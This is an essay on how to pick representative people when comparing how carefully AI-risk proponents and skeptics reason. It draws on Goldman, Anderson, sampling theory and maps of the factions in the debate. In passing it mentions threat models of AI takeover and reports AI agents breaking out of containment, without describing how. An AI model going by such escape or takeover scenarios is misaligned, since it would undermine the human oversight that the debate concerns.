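# Choosing whom to judge when comparing the epistemic conduct of AI risk proponents and skeptics

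## The problem of judging a camp by a few people

Proponents of AI risk hold that advanced artificial intelligence poses a serious risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of control. Skeptics reject that claim, or think the risk is too small or too speculative to deserve priority. The arguments draw on machine learning, economics and philosophy, and few outsiders can follow them far enough to settle anything. Many turn to the easier question of which side reasons more responsibly. They look at epistemic conduct, meaning how a person handles evidence and argument in public, including whether she describes her opponents accurately, answers criticism, corrects her errors and is honest about what she does not know. Usually they look at a few well-known people and then draw a conclusion about everyone on the same side.

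In an invented example, Ruth and Marek want to know which side is more careful, and neither has a stake in the answer. Each picks three famous proponents and three famous skeptics, then spends some weeks checking their quotations against the originals and noting who retracts mistakes that others point out. Ruth knows the proponents from academic work, so she picks two professors and a laboratory scientist, and she finds all three scrupulous. She knows the skeptics mostly from television and picks an investor, a columnist and a company founder. She catches all three attributing claims to opponents who never wrote them, and concludes that proponents are the careful ones. Marek knows the skeptics from academic work, so he picks three professors. His proponents are a campaigner, a podcaster and another founder, and he concludes that skeptics are the careful ones.

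Suppose all twelve of Ruth and Marek's judgments of individuals are accurate. Their verdicts on the two sides still contradict each other, and quite possibly both are wrong. If professors are careful and television personalities careless on both sides of the dispute, the sides may not differ at all, and Ruth and Marek have each measured the difference between professors and television personalities.

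### Why a novice looks at conduct

*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), gives the standard version of the outsider's problem, called the novice/2-experts problem. Two apparent experts contradict each other. A novice has no opinion on the subject, or too little confidence in her opinion to rely on it, and she will not become an expert before she has to decide. Goldman thought she can sometimes still be justified in trusting one expert more than the other, and he listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments the two experts give, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals by third parties who can judge expertise (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

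Much of that list helps little with AI catastrophe. Counting experts works best when nearly all of them agree, and experts on this question do not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also found that they disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

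Even a lopsided count could mislead, for a reason that Goldman set out in terms of probability. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose that expert X believes it. Learning that a second expert, Y, believes it too multiplies the odds on H by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, this ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The extreme case is a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. But even if Y follows X only 40% of the time, Y's agreement adds nothing as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

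Credentials do not decide the matter either. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the nearest thing computer science has to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this split as a sign of an immature field. That may be right, but it does not tell a novice which of the three to believe. Goldman's advice was to discount the biased party when the other shows no bias, but here each side can find a motive for bias in the other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who head two leading AI companies, are among those who warn of the danger,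 and LeCun, who dismisses it, has an AI company of his own.

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, and that a novice could check them without any expertise. In 2000, an ordinary person could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. A statement that is esoteric, or beyond the novice's reach, can thus become exoteric later, and an expert who repeatedly gets such statements right in advance has shown that she knows something. Forecasts of extinction are hard to check this way, because nobody will be left to check them if it happens, and if it has not happened by some date, that hardly refutes a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance.

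So far, shorter-range forecasts have not worked as a substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews a 2022 tournament of 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), in which 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that later occurred on four benchmarks, and domain experts had given 24.6%. This might count in favor of people who expect AI to move fast, but predicting fast progress is different from predicting catastrophe. Across all the resolved questions, the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero.

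A novice usually cannot judge the premises of an expert's argument, but Goldman pointed out that she can still watch how experts argue with each other. If one expert rebuts everything the other offers, and the other never rebuts the first, the novice may infer that the first probably has more expertise, and from this that the first is more likely to be right. Both inferences are fallible. Goldman warned that practised debaters and coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

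### Anderson's criteria

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) turned this sort of evidence into criteria for trustworthiness that she thought anyone with a high-school education and a web browser could apply. The criteria are expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility. She ranked expertise from laypeople up to the leaders of a field, including winners of major prizes. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio rank equally on AI expertise by this standard, so a layperson would have to compare them on honesty and epistemic responsibility.

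Four things count against a person's honesty:

- a conflict of interest, such as money from someone with a stake in the claim;
- earlier scientific dishonesty, such as plagiarism or faked data;
- misleading statements, including selective use of data and quotation out of context;
- persistent misrepresentation of opponents, or false accusations of dishonesty against them.

For Anderson, epistemic responsibility means being answerable to other inquirers. People fail at it when they evade peer review, for instance by taking their ideas to the press before making their case to experts, and when they promote crackpot theories in other fields or choose to associate with crackpots. The failure most useful to a lay judge is what Anderson called dialogic irrationality, which is repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, a denier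 of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, a paleontologist describes the line of fossils that leads to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. An onlooker who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier has not replied to the paleontologist. If the denier had objected that two of the fossils were reptiles, the objection would have been false, but it would have been a reply, and the onlooker could not have faulted the denier for failing to respond.

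Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use such criteria well in the disputes where they most need them. Persistent disputes tend to have credentialed, fluent people on both sides, and telling a good rebuttal from a merely smooth one takes expertise that novices lack. This seems right when the novice has to weigh the content of a reply, but it has less force against simpler checks. Comparing a quotation with its source, or finding out whether someone kept repeating an error after conceding it, takes little more than patience. Judging whether a paraphrase is fair falls somewhere in between.

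A further limit, which matters more for comparing camps, is that neither Goldman nor Anderson set out to grade the two sides of a dispute that has no consensus. Goldman's problem concerns two experts, and most of his evidence is about individual people. Anderson's criteria assess a testifier, and then a consensus of trustworthy testifiers. When there is no consensus, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment.

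Anderson judges a whole camp in passing. She follows one controversy in climate science, over a reconstruction of a thousand years of temperatures, and shows that critics kept alleging fraud after an official investigation had found errors but confirmed the substance. She then describes the conduct of climate change "denialists" in general, says that other controversies show the same pattern, and offers citations on request. The one controversy she documents could not support this general claim by itself, but she had other grounds for a low opinion of the camp, including a survey of the peer-reviewed literature in which no paper rejected the theory.

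### Three claims and the gaps between them

A reader who finishes this kind of checking with a low opinion of someone may believe that the person reasons badly, that the person's camp reasons badly, or that the camp's conclusion is false. Readers can easily slide from one of these beliefs to the next, but each step needs a premise that the checking did not supply.

Suppose Ruth has shown that her columnist misquotes opponents. To conclude anything about skeptics in general, she needs the further premise that the columnist is typical of them in this respect. Presenting an unusually poor exponent of a view as typical is called the weak man fallacy. To conclude that skeptics are worse than proponents, she also needs the premise that the proponents she picked are typical.

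Sometimes there is good reason to accept such a premise. Goldman allowed a novice to draw conclusions about a much wider class from a few experts with proven records, because the few had trained the others or vouched for them. Training could make the others resemble the few, although Goldman noted that some experts pass on their skill better than others. A columnist and a professor of robotics who happen to agree about extinction have no comparable connection.

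In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) generalizes, fairly carefully, from one person to a group. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, was widely covered in the news that month for warning that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus thought the prediction was wrong but took Coxon's account as evidence of what people at the two companies believe. Coxon had spent about three years there, so he could presumably report common thinking, though Marcus added that it was "presumably not universal". Three years among colleagues is a decent reason to trust someone's account of what they believe, but it would be a weaker reason to treat his own habits of argument as a sample of theirs.

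Marcus also objected in that post to falsehoods that other people were spreading about Coxon's career. Three weeks later, Forlini published an interview in which LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" and "crazy". LeCun also gave reasons, blaming recent incidents with AI agents on leaky test environments and poor oversight. Both men are skeptics about extinction, at least on a loose definition. Someone who had read only Marcus's post would have formed a quite different picture of skeptics from someone who had read only LeCun's interview, and a single post or interview is weak evidence even about the man himself.

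A camp can get credit, as well as blame, for what a few of its members do. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay, observes that when Hinton and Bengio spoke up about AI risk, they lent credence to the whole AI alignment community, which critics had faulted for having few machine learning experts among its supporters. Their support answered that criticism, but it had no bearing on how carefully the rest of the community reasons.

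An observer who infers from a camp's poor reasoning that its conclusion is false must assume that camps behave noticeably worse when they are wrong. Perhaps they do, but the difference has to be large for poor conduct to be strong evidence. Suppose a camp would show poor conduct 50% of the time if its conclusion were false and 40% of the time if it were true. Seeing poor conduct then multiplies the odds that the conclusion is false by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, so an observer who started at even odds ends at about 56%. Poor conduct on both sides also cannot refute both, since the risk is either serious or not. Anderson's own rule for an established consensus is that a few cases of error or dishonesty among its members do not overturn it.

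Choosing better people to judge can repair the step from person to camp. It does nothing for the step from camp to conclusion.

### Some terms from sampling

A camp is the set of people on one side of the dispute under a stated membership rule, and people disagree about what that rule should be. An exemplar is a person whose conduct someone takes as evidence about a camp. Ruth and Marek each had six exemplars.

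The sampling frame is the list or source from which the exemplars come. Ruth's frame was her academic reading for one camp and television for the other. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments of AI optimists and pessimists using the Lex Fridman podcast as its frame, so anyone who never appeared on that show is missing. This does little harm in a study that only describes arguments, but it would matter a lot if somebody used the same guests to compare how responsibly the two sides reason. A frame can also be a list of names. Anderson recounts how *Scientific American* examined a petition against the scientific consensus on climate change by taking a random sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science. Only one turned out to be an active researcher, and six said they would no longer sign.

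A stratum is a subgroup of a camp, such as academics or company leaders, that an investigator samples separately. If Ruth and Marek had compared professors with professors and founders with founders, they might not have contradicted each other.

Selection bias makes a sample of a camp, or of any other group, differ from the whole because some members were more likely than others to be included. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees' estimates of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment averaged 50.5% before a Harvard event on the subject. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Different wording and two years of progress in AI probably explain some of the difference, but people who give up an evening to hear about AI and extinction are unlikely to be representative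 of any wider group.

Small samples can mislead by chance as well as through selection bias. Suppose each camp has 200 members who speak in public, 120 of them careful and 80 careless, so the camps do not differ. If Ruth draws three names at random from each camp, she will find more careful people on one side than the other about 68% of the time. If Marek separately does the same, the two will reach opposite verdicts about 23% of the time. Drawing thirty names per camp would reduce the differences due to chance, but it would not correct the selection bias if Ruth kept finding all her skeptics on television.

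## Who counts as a proponent or a skeptic

Gary Marcus is hard to classify as a proponent or a skeptic. He does not expect AI to kill everyone by 2030, and he thinks that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. Those views sound like a skeptic's, but he also thinks that AI poses many real risks, and he favors strict regulation, as many proponents do. An observer has to decide which camp he is in, if either, before treating his conduct as evidence about anyone else.

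### Four membership rules

People sort the two sides in at least four ways, and they seldom announce which one they are using.

- By stated belief, people who have publicly called the risk serious are proponents, and people who have publicly disagreed are skeptics.
- By profession, people who work on AI safety are proponents, and people who build or study AI in other ways are skeptics.
- By affiliation, a person belongs with her organizations and movements. Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligent AI for many years, is a proponent, and someone in the academic AI ethics community is a skeptic.
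- By policy, people who want binding limits on AI companies are proponents, and people who oppose such limits are skeptics.

In easy cases, all the rules give the same result. They all classify Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects extinction and wants to shut down frontier development, as a proponent. But they give different results for people like the four in this table.

| | Stated belief | Profession | Affiliation | Policy |
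|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, critic of deep learning | Skeptic, at least about the near future | Skeptic | Neither | Proponent |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Proponent | Skeptic | Proponent | Proponent |
| Meredith Whittaker, AI ethics scholar | Skeptic | Skeptic | Skeptic | Proponent |
| Nora Belrose, safety researcher with a low risk estimate | Depends on the threshold | Proponent | Proponent | Probably skeptic |

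Amodei's row shows the trouble with classifying people by profession, which does not always predict what they say about AI risk. The rule has some merit, since Yampolskiy (2021) argued in *AI Risk Skepticism* that people whose careers and stock options depend on AI development will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. But in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whatever their motives, all signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

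A person's affiliation is a better guide to whom she talks to than to what she thinks. Belrose was one of 17 AI safety experts interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organization FAR AI published in 2024. She put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%. She worried more that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power, which she gave around a 5% chance. That worry is closer to those of many AI ethics scholars than to Yudkowsky's.

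The policy rule groups Marcus, Amodei and Whittaker together, although Whittaker has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "ghost story" and wants limits for different reasons. Belrose is also hard to classify under this rule. She wants to speed up open-source AI, which looks like a skeptic's policy, but has suggested that this might slow AI progress overall by taking revenue away from OpenAI.

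Stated belief seems the best of the four for comparing epistemic conduct, because the comparison is supposed to show how people who hold a view argue for it. But an observer still has to decide how large a risk counts as "serious". The median estimate among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%, so a rule that counts everyone at 5% or above as a proponent includes at least half of them, while a rule that requires more than 5% includes at most half. People like round numbers, so many researchers may have answered exactly 5%, and the two rules could produce very different numbers of proponents.

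The time horizon needs stating too, because Marcus's confidence about 2030 does not commit him to any view about 2060. Interpreting Belrose's 5% also requires deciding whether permanent control by a small human elite counts as humanity permanently losing control.

Some critics object more to the claim's vagueness than to any particular number. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and the vulnerability of that value. He grants that the exposure is enormous if it includes all future human life, but objects that "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard and that more mundane losses are far likelier. He is a skeptic because he finds the risk too speculative, and an observer who sorted people only by their probability estimates would have trouble placing him.

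The word "skeptic" causes errors because it has several meanings. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* introduces Marcus as a "critic/skeptic of AI", which could mean that he doubts AI's abilities, its benefits or its dangers. Someone can doubt the first two and fear the third. Yampolskiy uses "AI safety skeptic" for a person who accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can make AI safe, which also describes some of the most pessimistic proponents. A search for the word would therefore turn up people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

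Someone who publicly argues for a claim counts as its proponent, even if they don't believe it, because the evidence here is public conduct. Company leaders may talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, or because they expect to profit from regulation. If Amodei were insincere, that would count against the honesty of one proponent, but it would not make him a skeptic.

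### Published maps of the dispute

Most writers who have mapped the dispute use more than two groups, and they define the groups differently. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) sorted people by the dangers they emphasize, the language they use and the interests they serve. Their "doomsayers", such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn about extinction. Their "reformers", including Safiya Umoja Noble and Cathy O'Neil, work on harms AI already causes, such as racist policing and biased hiring. Their "warriors", including Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, talk about national security and competition. Reformers are usually skeptics by stated belief, but warriors could be on either side, since a person can want to beat China whether or not she expects AI to escape control.

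*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead sorts people by their estimate of the risk and their confidence in it. Doomers, such as Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, often put the chance of catastrophe above 95%. Dismissers think the risk should play no part in policy. Worriers are everyone in between, with estimates from below 0.1% to above 90%. The post first explained doomers' pessimism by their belief that intelligence has a "secret sauce" that an AI either has or lacks. A commenter replied that Leahy, one of the post's two examples of a doomer, is so worried because he thinks the opposite, that there is no secret sauce left to find.

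A third scheme, from Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, sorts people by what they expect AI to become:

- in the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligent AI will be able to overpower everyone else;
- in the extinction doctrine, humanity will probably lose control of such AI, and die out or become permanently powerless;
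- in the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much of the work that people do, without extinction and without upending economics or geopolitics.

The last group contains most skeptics, but also some people who would not expect to be included. Amadori and colleagues think that Altman and Amodei can both "embody" the replacement doctrine in their essays, although they mention that both men signed the extinction statement. They also cite Amodei's essay on export controls to set out the dominance doctrine, and an interview with him to show that adherents of that doctrine can fear loss of control. They name Leopold Aschenbrenner as someone who fits cleanly into one category, but then cite him as an example of the same overlap. They do acknowledge that the boundaries are porous and that many experts hedge.

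People can also be grouped by whether they belong to the AI ethics or AI safety community. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes stereotypes of the two communities and argues against those stereotypes. The main real difference, according to the paper, is how likely each community thinks AI agents are to escape human control. Both distrust technology companies' commitment to responsibility, and many people hold some views from each. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, adds a third group, AI accelerationists, who fear that excessive caution will delay the benefits of AI. He found that people had proposed all three ways of grouping two of these against the other.

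Häggström's three pairings of AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism each use a different membership rule. The first sorts people by belief. In a 2023 debate on whether the existential risk is real, the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. The second sorts by policy. Häggström would rather see ethics and safety allied against accelerationism, because both want companies to proceed with caution. The third sorts by affiliation. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety and accelerationism against ethics, on the ground that both grew out of the same futurist movements. All three pairings can be accurate at once, so someone who says that "the critics" argue badly may mean both LeCun and Mitchell, or only one of them.

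Altman is a useful test of how far the maps agree. Schneier and Sanders class him as a warrior, while Amadori and colleagues class him as an adherent of replacement. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post suggested he might be a worrier who wants to push ahead, and Häggström complains that lab heads like him at least claim to care about safety while racing like accelerationists. Judged by his stated beliefs, he has been a proponent since at least 2023.

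Yampolskiy gives a good catalogue of skeptics' arguments but does not cover proponents. He sorts objections to AI risk into six classes (priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous) and lists 35 objections by name. He also helpfully reserves "denier" for people who reject all concern about AI, including concern about systems already in use, so an ethics scholar who worries about biased hiring software would not be a denier.

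His list of types of skeptic is less safe to use for comparing conduct. It includes non-experts, experts in the wrong field, professional skeptics, people ignorant of the literature, people who have met only weak arguments, and people with conflicts of interest or biases. It has no type for someone who knows the literature, has weighed the best arguments and still finds them unconvincing. An investigator who used this list to recruit skeptics would find poor conduct because the list selects for it. Schneier and Sanders, who say they agree with the reformers, do something similar when they include money in their description of the warriors. A rule for choosing whose conduct to judge should not mention conduct or motive.

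### Whether skeptics are a residual category

The maps suggest an argument against comparing the two camps at all. All that skeptics have in common is that they reject the claim proponents share, so an average of skeptics' conduct doesn't describe anyone in particular.

The part about skeptics' variety is hard to dispute. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* gives five reasons that people have for dismissing the risk:

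- dangerous AI is very far away;
- it will arrive gradually enough for society to adjust;
- controlling it will be easy;
- the proposed remedies are worse than the problem;
- it would not be so bad if AI replaced humanity.

The last two do not require a person to think that the risk is small. Someone who expects AI to exterminate humanity and does not mind is a proponent by stated belief, but the post groups her with the dismissers. Yampolskiy's catalogue is similarly mixed. Different people in it say that superintelligence is impossible, that it will be benevolent, that AI can never be safe, or that the problem will more or less solve itself.

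Häggström bases the case for existential risk from AI on three premises: machines could be vastly better than humans at what it takes to seize power, people can build such machines in the not-too-distant future, and without great care the machines may end up with goals that conflict with human welfare. Anyone who accepts the conclusion on these grounds must accept all three premises, but a skeptic can reject any one, any two or all three, which gives seven possible combinations.

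But there is more than one argument for the risk. Some proponents expect a sudden takeover, some a slow surrender of control to machines, and some a collapse of the institutions that people depend on. Suppose a second argument, with three premises of its own, would also be enough to establish the conclusion. There are then 64 ways to accept or reject the six premises, and 15 of them make a person a proponent while 49 make a person a skeptic. Skeptics can still differ in more ways, but proponents no longer need to share any premise. These numbers count possible positions, not people. People may cluster in a few positions, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* identified two such clusters among experts.

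The fact that people hold a view for different reasons also does not show that an average of their conduct is meaningless. Suppose that 50 of 100 skeptics are scholars and 50 are investors, and that 45 of the scholars and 15 of the investors are careful with evidence. The average, 60%, is the right figure for a skeptic picked at random, but a bad guide to one known to be an investor. The same would be true of 100 proponents with the same mixture. The average would mean less for skeptics only if their conduct varied more than that of proponents, and differences in their reasons do not establish this. The maps record what people think and sometimes what they want, but not how carefully the members of each group handle evidence.

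Skeptics are a mixed group, so if their conduct turned out to be worse on average, the reason might be how many investors the group includes and how much weight the observer gives them. It need not be that skepticism attracts careless people or makes them careless. The size of the group also depends on who counts as a proponent, because everyone else is counted as a skeptic. Raising the threshold for a "serious" risk from 1% to 10% would turn everyone whose estimate falls in between into a skeptic, including many people who work on AI safety because the risk worries them.

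### How far proponents disagree among themselves

Defenders of the comparison can reply that proponents are also a mixed group. *Big Picture AI Safety* is good evidence of this, because its interviewer asked people inside the field what they expected, what they wanted to do about it, and what mistakes the field had made. The answers date from before the recent surge in AI abilities, so they show how much the field disagreed then, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

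Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. One of these two, Alex Turner, argued that language models had turned out to understand what people meant well, unlike the literal-minded genies of earlier stories. He thought AI might take over if a person told it to. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that could not follow social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions. Daniel Filan imagined AIs running the economy without humans and leaving them something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps Australia.

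They also disagreed about how AI would develop. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model with some adjustments, and four thought it would be quite different. Four considered a very fast transition likely, and one considered it unlikely. Seven stressed regulation as a remedy, while two were unenthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow development, and one explicitly opposed this. Turner would have preferred a slower pace, but he opposed a pause because he thought the threat models behind it were baseless. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks, was the most popular research direction, with six votes for it and two against.

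The interviewer did not raise every topic with every respondent, so seven votes for takeover do not imply ten against. The interviewer also chose people partly for diversity of opinion, which would tend to exaggerate the field's divisions. On the other hand, nobody from MIRI was available, so the most pessimistic end of the field was missing. Everyone interviewed also already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The sample is evidence that proponents disagree about a lot, but it can't be used to estimate what share of them holds any given view.

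The disagreements have continued since the interviews. In November 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano gave a 50% chance that things would end disastrously if AI companies pressed ahead as fast as they could. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wanted to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment were ready. Altman also wants more caution, but he has said that "pacing" does not mean stopping and that progress will remain rapid. People can be proponents whether they think a pause is essential or unnecessary.

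Timelines do not separate proponents from skeptics. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and Erdil gives about 20%. Both think civilization needs a plan for such a world. They also disagree about how well future AIs are likely to treat us, which is much more relevant than their timelines to whether either man is a proponent.

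Proponents seem to have more in common than skeptics do. They share the claim that AI could cause a disaster, and when they argue about mechanisms, they are arguing about how the same kind of disaster might happen. A skeptic who thinks superintelligence is impossible and one who would welcome it as humanity's successor have hardly anything to discuss. But this is a difference of degree, so an observer has reason to divide both camps into subgroups, not just the skeptics.

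### Changes of side in 2026

Membership of both groups also changes, and much of it appeared to change at once in 2026. Some of these shifts were changes in belief, some were changes in policy, and some existed mainly in headlines.

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It now has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the option to slow down or pause in case it became necessary, but they had not yet asked anyone to do either, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) nevertheless reported that they had urged the government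 to slow AI development. An observer who sorted people by the policy they supported, and relied on ABC11 for that information, would attribute to more than a thousand people a demand they had not made.

Signing is also weak evidence of belief. The signatories agreed that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond our ability to understand or control it, which is close to the proponents' claim but does not mention extinction or permanence. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival requires slowing it down. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, society should be intentional about how it arrives. Christian Ryan of Anthropic was concerned for the liberties of the free world. Gao's comment makes him a proponent. Weidinger and Ryan might be proponents too, but many skeptics could have written the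 same comments.

On September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies need to pace development, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, treats this as a startling reversal. It may have been a reversal in policy, but it was much less of a change in belief, because Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Berkowitz also writes that Musk had "pointedly" not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Amadori and colleagues list him among the signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on AI experiments.

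Zuckerberg did not join them. Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that he had pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg and Altman, whom Schneier and Sanders had put in the same faction in 2023, were now opponents on this question. An observer who went by affiliation would also have been misled, since Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July letter.

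Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, changed his mind in November about when superintelligence will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would probably have put it at least the better part of a decade away, and that he now expects it by 2030. His reasons include how quickly AI went from failing at arithmetic to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Someone who dismissed the danger only because advanced AI was far off would lose that reason if she accepted Patel's new timeline. But it would be a mistake to record his essay as a skeptic's conversion, because a person can expect superintelligence soon and also expect it to be friendly.

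### Whether past conduct moves with the person

When someone really does change sides, her earlier record clearly still counts towards how far to trust her personally. Patel treats his own record this way in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A reader had doubted that he used AI for real work, and he replied that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic abilities to learn. That history makes him somewhat more credible when he defends his new view, at least if he argued the old one well.

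When people switch sides, it matters a lot to a comparison of the camps which one their earlier records are assigned to. Suppose each camp has 100 members, of whom 60 are careful. Ten careful skeptics then become proponents, and nobody's habits change. If an observer sorts the old records by current membership, 70 of 110 proponents are careful (about 64%), compared with 50 of 90 skeptics (about 56%). If she sorts them by what people believed when they made them, both camps are at 60%.

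Both figures are correct. The first shows who is in each camp now, and it may be informative that careful people were the ones who switched. But if the observer wants to know how people argue while they hold a view, she should count a 2024 article for the camp its author belonged to that year. Otherwise proponents could get credit for arguments made against their own side, and skeptics' worst mistakes could be left out of their record because the people who made them had switched. The same problem arises when proponents become skeptics. Yampolskiy notes that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, whom he lists among the skeptics, was an early leader in AI safety.

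Changing camps is also conduct that an observer can judge. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists, himself included, would have said that the time to worry was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. He says that both have now happened and that he has updated accordingly. He has contempt for people who once denied that AI would do such things, now claim that nobody ever denied it, and name some further feat that would really convince them. An observer can check for this without knowing anything about AI, by comparing a person's earlier statements with her current account of them. It is harder to decide which camp should get credit for an honest retraction, since the person is moving from one to the other. An observer could reasonably leave it out of both camps' totals and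 count it only when judging the individual.

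## What makes an exemplar representative

Once Ruth has a membership rule, she can list the proponents and the skeptics, but she still has to decide whose conduct to examine. The natural advice is to pick "representative" people. A representative proponent could be an ordinary one, the one whose writing persuaded the others, the one with the best arguments, the one with the most alarming views, or one of several who together cover the range. These will often be different people, and bad conduct by one supports different conclusions from bad conduct by another.

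Social scientists face a similar choice when they can study only a few countries or organizations closely. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, began by explaining why these researchers should not choose cases at random. They had a computer draw random samples from a population whose members scored between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The averages of 500 samples of 1,000 members each had a standard deviation of about 0.009. For 500 samples of five members each, it was about 0.128, so an average of 0.37 or 0.63 was not unusual. They concluded that researchers who can study only a few cases should choose them deliberately, and they described seven ways to do so.

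In later simulations in *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*, simple random sampling was among the best of nine methods, along with two of Seawright and Gerring's techniques. So random selection may be fine in general, and may be a problem mainly when the sample is very small.

The techniques need some adapting for comparisons of camps. Seawright and Gerring were mostly interested in causes, such as whether wealth makes countries democratic, and they warned that descriptive studies might need other procedures. Comparing two camps' conduct is descriptive, and Gerring's *Case Study Research* lists only typical and diverse cases for descriptive studies. The techniques also assume that the researcher knows what the whole population looks like. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, calls this a big assumption for subjects like protests and social movements, whose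 boundaries are hard to observe. The same problem arises here, since nobody has a complete list of skeptics.

With those adjustments, there are at least five senses in which an exemplar can represent a camp.

| Sense | Definition | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Near the middle of the camp on a stated trait | What is an ordinary member like? |
| Influential | Shapes what other members believe or how they argue | Where do members get their views and habits? |
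| Strongest | Makes the best available case for the camp's view | How well can anyone defend this view? |
| Extreme | At the edge of the camp on a stated trait | How far does the camp extend? |
| Spanning | One of a set that covers the camp's main varieties | What kinds of members does the camp have? |

### Typical members and spanning sets

In Seawright and Gerring's example, richer countries tend to be more democratic, and a typical country is about as democratic as its wealth would predict. They found 26 countries that fit this pattern closely enough to count as typical. They also warned that a country can fit the pattern and still be unusual in other respects, and the same is true of people. A proponent whose risk estimate is the median for her camp may be far more careful than her colleagues when she quotes someone. An observer has to know something about how the others behave before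 calling her conduct typical.

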